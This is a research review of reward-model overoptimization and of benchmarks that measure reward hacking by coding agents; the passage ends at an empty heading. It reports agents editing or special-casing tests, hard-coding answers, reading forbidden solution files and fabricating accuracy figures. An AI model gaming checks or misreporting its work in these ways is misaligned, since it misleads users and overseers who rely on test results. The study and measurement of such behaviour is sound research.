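To measure the decline, researchers would need to know the true quality of answers at many points during optimization, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the quality of the results.

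They optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which has the language model write n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The language model doesn't change, so n alone determines how strong the optimization is. The second was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent.

To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimized one with probability π(y), then

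KL = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. An unchanged model is at 0 nats. A model that now gives only answers that together made up a thousandth of its original output, in the same relative proportions, is at ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Rank the starting model's answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the winner among n answers has the probability density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. Putting this density into the formula gives

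KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so that 1,000 answers correspond to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues set d = √KL and measured the gold score R in standard deviations above the starting model's average. Two simple formulas fitted their data:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α stands for the gain from optimization and β for the rate at which errors in the proxy reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data well and did not derive them from a theory. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

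The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

The table works through the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
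|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Sampling sixteen answers already achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. With these coefficients, a developer would have to sample roughly 200 billion answers per prompt before the one the reward model picked was no better than a random one, which nobody would do by accident. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

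The coefficients of the two formulas can't be compared directly. In the formula for reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.2 would put the peak near 3,000 nats. Reinforcement learning also uses many more nats than the other method for the same improvement and for the same damage. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold score.

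The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They also tested how well the reinforcement-learning formula extrapolated, but only on data they had already collected. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising while the gold score fell and is the only score a developer without a gold model would see.

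### Bigger models and tighter limits

As proxy reward models got larger, the coefficients changed smoothly and β fell, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which suggests that the larger model did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger model started from better answers and gained less from optimization. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and both models were far too weak to work out what the proxy rewards and aim for it.

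To keep the model close to where it started, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty had no benefit over stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

Their formula suggests that collecting fresh labels should work better. Suppose developers split the training into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If distances add up across rounds and the coefficients stay the same, every round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

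R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is higher than before by βd log k. It also implies that the peak lies k times further out. That can't hold for large k, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not test it.

### Why ordinary noise is not enough

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves with a classification of Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. The mildest is regressional. Let the proxy score be X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed. For answers whose proxy score is s, the expected true quality is

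E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, the expected gain in quality is 3/4 of the gain in score, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. High scores are partly due to luck, so they tend to overestimate true quality. But this fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Regressional Goodhart can therefore make expected quality rise more slowly with the score, but it can't make it fall.

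Causal Goodhart behaves much the same way. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy that has learned to reward length will favour long answers even when they are no more informative. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better within that range but worse beyond a certain length. The last type, adversarial Goodhart, requires a model that deliberately manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues did not expect from models this weak. They attribute the decline mostly to the extremal type, though their experiment does not isolate it.

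Another explanation needs no answers outside the familiar range. The regressional formula assumes that the noise is equally large for good and bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) drops this assumption for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one when

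μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n)

and solving for n gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the means are 1 point apart. The crossover comes at about 3,000 answers if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, but at about 7 if they differ by 0.5. A small change in how much the reward model's scores for bad answers vary can therefore determine whether overoptimization is rare or common.

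Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more general account of best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The expected quality of the winner is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

and it can fall as n grows only if Q turns downwards somewhere. With 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking, so what happens up there matters far more than how well the reward model ranks typical answers. In one of their simulations that ended in a decline, the reward's rank accuracy was still 0.828. Developers usually judge reward models by average accuracy of this kind, which could easily miss the fault.

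### Heavy-tailed errors

How true quality changes at very high reward scores depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, very large ones are so rare that a very high score still indicates a good answer, and quality keeps improving with n. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls off exponentially, quality levels off. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential, an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error, and quality falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer. If the errors are normal but not independent of quality, and are largest for the worst answers, quality can end up lower than that of a randomly chosen answer.

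In reinforcement learning, heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and be no more useful than when it started. It can do this by very occasionally giving an extremely overrated answer. If a fraction c/t of its answers have error t, its average reward rises by c. If the starting model gave such answers with a much smaller probability q, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log[(c/t)/q] nats.

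If c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the model gives the overrated answer once in 100,000 cases. The resulting KL divergence is 0.00016 nats if q has a heavy tail that falls off as 1/t², and about 10 nats if q falls off as exp(−t). As t grows, the first figure approaches zero while the second stays at about 10. A penalty on KL divergence would therefore prevent this strategy when errors are light-tailed but have little effect when they are heavy-tailed.

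Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because n draws can only produce answers that the starting model gives reasonably often. For a broad class of reward distributions, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the average reward at order (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ allows a heavier tail. This limits the proxy score, but true quality can still fall back to its starting level in the way Gui and colleagues describe.

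Evidence so far on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is mostly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. A policy that produced the best one they found in 1% of cases would have incurred 13 nats of KL divergence for an average reward gain of less than 0.03. But their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of true quality. Uneven errors violate this condition, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice.

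Gui and colleagues looked for declines in true quality in public data, using 65 combinations of task and reward model and answers that could be checked for correctness. Declines were rare, and all of them were in code generation. However, each prompt came with only 32 answers, and best-of-32 amounts to about 2.5 nats, so a decline that starts at a thousand answers would not show up. With 256 answers per problem, they found one clear decline, in a reward model that saw only the answers to mathematics problems, without the questions. Its accuracy was highest when it chose among 4 answers and had dropped by 6 percentage points by 256. There was no clear decline when they included the questions, or when they masked the questions but kept the usual format, so the unfamiliar format probably did more harm than the missing information.

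### Training without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model. In direct preference optimization and related methods, they train the language model itself to be more likely to give the preferred answer of each pair and less likely to give the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rose and then fell. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven settings of the KL limit, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those in the dataset. Beyond a certain KL divergence, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries less often. With looser limits, the models were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

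The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form used in the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. However, the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three methods.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little a set of comparisons constrains the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contains two comparisons. In one, the rater preferred the first answer to the second, and in the other, the second to the first. Training then requires only that the model be equally likely to give either of these answers. A model that gives each of them half the time meets this requirement, but so does a model that always gives the third answer, which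 no rater saw. With real text, raters never see almost all of the possible answers. Training loss and accuracy on preference pairs also gave little warning of the decline, since neither was closely related to the quality of the summaries.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

If the trouble comes from sparse data, a developer would like to know how far a given number of comparisons allows them to go. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

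√min(log M, K)

They model the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is expected to be about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so they cap the gain at about σ√(2 log 2M). A budget of K nats separately caps it at σ√(2K). The lower cap applies, so using more than log M nats brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

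Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, √log M predicted the peaks better than log M by a statistically significant margin. When they added noise that flipped a third of the labels, the fits explained only around 95% of the variation.

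Each fit uses ten trained proxies, and nobody trained a language model in these tests. The data are much stronger evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M than for √log M specifically. Returns from more comparisons are poor under any logarithmic law. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take 130 billion comparisons.

The law describes the best gain a developer could get, so it doesn't show the decline seen in the curves of Gao and colleagues. It also doesn't settle how many nats of optimization to use. The version that Aouad and colleagues can prove a developer will reach has √M in place of M, so a dataset of 300,000 comparisons could justify 12.6 nats or 6.3, depending on the version. Both figures are smaller if only a fraction of the data bears on any one prompt.

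### Several reward models at once

Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel some of their mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show where this stops working. If J models each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

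If reward models' errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5σ². Averaging does not remove the errors the models share, and a search for high scores will find them. Disagreement among the models does not reveal these errors. If all five models overrate long answers, they agree with one another, and their scores look the same as if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check quality independently of the models.

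According to Afrin and Shihab, earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimization, particularly when their members differ before fine-tuning, but some failures got past every member. In Afrin and Shihab's own test, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each grade-school math problem, written by a small model that solved only 3% of the problems. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

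### What the gold score stands for

The main experiments behind these curves used another model's scores, called gold scores, as the measure of true quality. One riddle in Gao and colleagues' data asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, so it too ranked the better answer lower. This is a single prompt, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions are much noisier than the average.

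The curves of Gao and colleagues measure how far two related models diverge under optimization. Both models have the same architecture, and their errors probably overlap, so real people's ratings might start to fall sooner than the gold model's scores did. The setup also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an example of this gap, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The checkable answers used by Gui and colleagues avoid both problems, so the rarity of declines in their data is worth taking seriously, though the data only go up to 32 answers.

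The curves support the first link of the risk argument. Optimizing against an imperfect grader predictably made the answers of general-purpose language models worse, though the models were small by current standards. The curves also bear on the third link, because the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls, and a developer who watches only that score will miss the decline. The developer can still have people rate a sample of answers and go back to an earlier version of the model. The second link requires a model to have a goal, and an average score does not show whether it has one. None of these models had an overseer to resist or could do anything worse than answer badly. Marklund and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that optimizing a flawed objective can end in catastrophe, but their argument is about agents that choose among a vast range of outcomes.

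It is also doubtful how far the curves apply to coding agents, which developers now train largely against tests. A pass-or-fail test has no extreme scores to optimize toward, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. If correct programs always pass and wrong ones sometimes do, the chance of picking a correct program at random from those that pass never falls as n grows, because more attempts only make it more likely that at least one passes. Training, however, reinforces every program that passes, including the wrong ones. Wrong programs can therefore come to make up a larger share of those that pass, and the formulas for reward models do not predict how large.

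## How do purpose-built tests measure reward hacking in coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and try again when something fails. Developers mostly judge its work by running tests, and an ordinary benchmark counts every program that passes as a success. To find out how many of those passes are genuine, researchers have built benchmarks of several kinds. In some, no honest program can pass. In others, researchers hide some of the tests from the agent, or leave a shortcut available and record whether the agent takes it. Each design makes its own assumption about what counts as cheating, and the measured rates of cheating depend heavily on it.

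### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks whose unit tests contradict the written specification. A language model created these contradictions by altering the original tests. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 when the task is to count certain integers and the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second one requires a different result for the same input. An agent can pass only by breaking the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

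Zhong and colleagues made 103 tasks of each version from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in existing software projects. They kept a SWE-bench task only if the official repair and the unrepaired program both failed the altered tests. They did not check the contest problems this way because those had no standard solutions. Agents were told not to change the test files but could read and edit them, and they could submit up to 10 times.

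GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the tests, changed how the program compared values, or kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could produce two different results.

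These rates are high given that Zhong and colleagues wrote the instructions to minimize cheating, telling the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On the conflicting contest problems, looser wording raised GPT-5's rate from 1% under the strictest prompt to 92% under a loose one, and o3's from 33% to over 85%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

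The 92% is weaker evidence of misconduct than the 54%. The loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that put the tests first was still following one of its two instructions. Another prompt left out the request to pass the tests and still produced rates above 85%, but it also didn't tell the agent what to do about a contradiction. The prompt that produced the 54% did, and GPT-5 disregarded those instructions.

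Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that handed the task to a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore seems to have come from being kept in a loop that rejected every honest answer. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of passing tests by any means, which the second link of the risk argument would need.

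The measure misses agents that try to cheat and fail, so it partly reflects skill. Agents cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks, perhaps because they have to understand a program before they can find a way around its tests. The measure also treats very different acts alike. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object in *EvilGenie* that many of the counted cases consist of correcting a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want, even though the instructions forbade it. An agent can still deliver a correct program if it corrects the test, but not if it changes the program to pass the wrong test.

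### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, left honest success possible and hid some of the tests. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents see a specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. The held-out tests combine the features, as real use would. A reference program passes both sets, so the tasks are solvable. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

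Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

Partway through one run on the C compiler task, for example, the agent (OpenAI's Codex) had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a Δ of 10 percentage points. The agent also produced a program that compiled nothing and only looked up stored copies of the visible tests' expected outputs. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, a Δ of 97 points.

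The agent wrote both programs, but the search program that managed the run chose between them. It kept the second because its visible score was higher, and so discarded the better one. This is the same problem as best-of-n selection with a reward model, except that tests provide the score.

Such blatant exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent built features that worked alone but not together. In one SQL database, selecting, joining and grouping records each worked, but queries that combined them failed because the parts did not share information about columns. The database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say that this is not deliberate reward hacking, yet they call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as gaming the proxy. They reason that the held-out tests check only what the specification already requires,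 so a compliant program would pass both sets.

That argument shows that the program is incomplete, but an honest programmer of limited skill would leave the same gap. Several of Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that limited skill explains much of it. Weaker models had larger gaps. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database but rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and it hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that some combinations were hard to implement. Even the improvement on the database is uncertain, because that task has only 11 held-out tests and each one changes the score by 9 points.

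Zhao and colleagues also scored a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the tests used in its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too. The result does show that incomplete tests can leave faults in the product. But nobody had optimized this compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so the 14.5-point difference between its two scores (Δ) doesn't measure gaming of those tests.

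The measure can also err in the other direction, because a program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and gets a Δ of zero. Δ therefore means little without the held-out score. The paper's abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but the body gives the figure as 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size predicts the gap poorly (R² = 0.21).

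An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix, applied the same idea to code for graphics processors. Agents optimized the speed of a small piece of code tested alone, and the researchers then measured whether it sped up the training of a full model. In 73.8% of cases, the code ran faster alone but did not improve the full workload. The gap between the success rates on the isolated and full-workload tests grew from 26.4 points after 10 optimization steps to 57.8 after 100. This resembles the way reward-model scores keep rising after quality has stopped improving. Some of these cases probably weren't reward hacking, since a real improvement to one component may make no difference to the whole.

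### Comparing detectors with human review

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared several ways of detecting cheating. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with the test cases and the script that ran them, so the agents could copy the expected answers or change the tests. For each problem, the researchers withheld 30% of the test cases, up to a maximum of 10. They also recorded any change to the test files and had language models judge the finished programs. People then reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

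On the 145 problems with sound tests, outright cheating was rare. Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in 0.7% of them, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script once, though its solution was correct anyway. But Claude Code also wrote "heuristic" solutions to 20.7% of the problems. These programs handled many of the test cases without solving the problem in general, for instance by always returning 0 for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned but not as reward hacking; counting them would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to about 23%.

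The held-out tests produced both false positives and false negatives. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest programs that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic programs passed every hidden test. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded solutions to the sound problems failed even the visible tests, so neither Δ nor the pass rate in ImpossibleBench would have counted them.

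The model judges did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two older models made no errors. However, the comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases in 308 programs. Apart from spot checks, people looked only at programs that some detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would have counted as honest.

Contest programs are also short. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models judge runs that had passed impossible tests and so must have cheated. The judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. In one missed case, the judge accepted Claude Opus 4.1's claim that the wrong behaviour was necessary for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented this excuse or misunderstood the task. The difference matters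 little for the third link, detection, because a plausible mistake gets past a reviewer as easily as an invented excuse.

The remaining nine problems in EvilGenie were ambiguous, with tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Hard-coding was much more common on these problems. Codex did it on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Gabor and colleagues contrast this with the impossible contest problems, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cheated, and suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code a correct alternative answer than a wrong one. Nine problems are too few to settle that, but it is hard to judge whether an agent has done anything wrong when it matches one arbitrary but valid answer.

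### Planted opportunities

Another approach is to give the model a way to cheat and see whether it uses it. In an early example, a 2025 study by Palisade Research, models played chess with access to the game's entire codebase, and a language model checked the records for cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports that the reasoning models that gamed the setup included o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar experiment with tic-tac-toe. The models that cheated mostly edited the file that stored the board state, and some tried to weaken their opponent. Their behavior varied with the prompt. When the prompt was about not losing, they often left the game rather than make a move that might lose it.

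In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) set out to detect cheating without a judge. They placed 21 text games inside a simulated file system and planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, or a file that revealed or altered what the opponent was told. Software then checked every action against a fixed rule and recorded a hack if, for example, an agent opened the solution file.

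Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of three-game series included at least one hack, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model with an independent 10% chance of cheating in each game would have a rate of 27% by this measure. Models also differed in which opportunities they took. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of series but opened the solution file in only 10%, while o3 opened the solution file in 29.1% and never read the opponent's instructions.

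GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the planted files but triggered the planted bugs in 40% of series. This looks more like poor play than cheating. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and a model that loses track of the rules will do that by accident. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models may trigger a bug unintentionally and that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

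Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think the cheating was not a slip. In some written reasoning, models acknowledged the rules and then dismissed the legitimate way to play. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Repetition makes a slip unlikely, but a model may also have concluded from the first game that the environment permits cheating. The prompt told models to follow the rules of the game and did not mention the other files. Roth and colleagues left it vague on purpose, because real instructions never list everything an agent must not do. When they explicitly forbade hacking, all five models they tested hacked less but did not stop.

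Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. They copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named "admin" in the agent's workspace and logged every access to those files. Five agents attempted every task under five levels of warning, producing 2,225 traces. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

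| Instruction to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
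| Do not read the admin folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The behavior in the first row is hard to interpret as misconduct. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they reprint only explains what the files are for. An agent that finds reference material in its own workspace could reasonably assume it is allowed to use it. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it, but the run is still logged as a hack.

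The explicit prohibitions in the last two rows leave no such doubt. Without a warning, the four agents other than Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files in 33% of their combined runs. Under each prohibition, they did so in 4 of 351 runs, or about 1%. Most of these agents' access without a warning therefore happened because they had not been told to leave the files alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accessed the folder in 14 of 86 runs after an explicit order not to read it. In one run under the same order, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still execute the files because the instruction banned only reading them.

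Roth and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the software detects only the hacks they planted. The rates are lower bounds only if every access counts as a hack. They argue more convincingly that the second row should be taken seriously because it is closest to real use. A developer can tell an agent not to cheat but cannot name a vulnerability that nobody has found yet. The general warning cut the rate by only about half for four of the agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate went up.

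*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks. Judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking, and a general prompt stressing valid results lowered that figure by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents frequently submitted results they had recognized as invalid, which is stronger evidence of a violation than opening a file. The benchmark covers only three kinds of shortcut, all in tables of artificial data.

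### Longer workflows and research tasks

Thaman's benchmark uses longer tasks and has no planted traps. He says he followed common practice, which often leaves checking scripts and information about the answers where an agent can find them. The benchmark has four kinds of workflow, such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs, each with six steps. It identifies exploits by applying fixed rules to each run's record of commands and files.

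Rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To check his rules, Thaman reviewed 50 runs they had flagged and 50 they had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and he found no exploits among the unflagged ones. Finding none in 50 is still compatible with exploits in up to 7% of unflagged runs, which is as high as the exploit rates he reports for most of the models.

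Two of his examples show how much the category covers. In one, o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers, found an index that already listed them, and copied the list. Its instructions didn't rule this out, and a user would have got the right identifiers. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, made up plausible accuracy figures, and handed in an empty file instead of a trained model, which no user would accept. Across all models, 31% of exploits faked or skipped steps, and 24% used leaked information.

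Thaman also made harder variants of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. No model's exploit rate fell. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models that had shown no exploits reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither of those two small increases is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models is. A score of zero on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder tasks. When tasks were chained together, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first one that the grader checks against criteria hidden from the agent.

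Thaman restricted access to files, verified each step and protected the grading code. These simple precautions cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the agents evidently did not need the exploits to succeed. This result counts against the third link for exploits that developers already know about, but Thaman expects the precautions to help less as models find subtler exploits.

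Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, studied agents that also control how their own results are measured. They gave 17 models one session on each of 38 tasks, with a target score and no mention of cheating. A separate evaluator read the full record of each session, aided by automatic checks for actions such as opening hidden labels or changing the grader. The hack rate was 2.9% on the 18 tasks that asked for a specific working program and 30.5% on the 20 open-ended tasks, where the agent ran more of the research itself.

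Every model hacked at least three tasks, and the type of task mattered much more than the choice of model. In one task, which involved certifying a model's performance, every agent that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself. Research tasks give an agent more control over the evidence, so it has more ways to get a good score without a good result. Their rules are also less definite. Huang and colleagues count a method as an exploit if it earns credit without following the intended evaluation protocol, so the evaluator has to decide what was intended. With one session per model and task, a few permissive tasks can also account for a large share of the total.

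In the 51 sessions where they could identify when the hacking began, it started at a median of 71% of the way through, and in 27 of them it followed something the agent had come across, such as exposed labels. These figures are for the first attempt to exploit the evaluation. Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench instead recorded when agents first opened a file, and half of these first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. Both patterns would fit agents that look around early and turn to an exploit later, once they have learned how the scoring works. If so, these agents took opportunities as they arose rather than setting out to cheat.

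### Disagreement between suites

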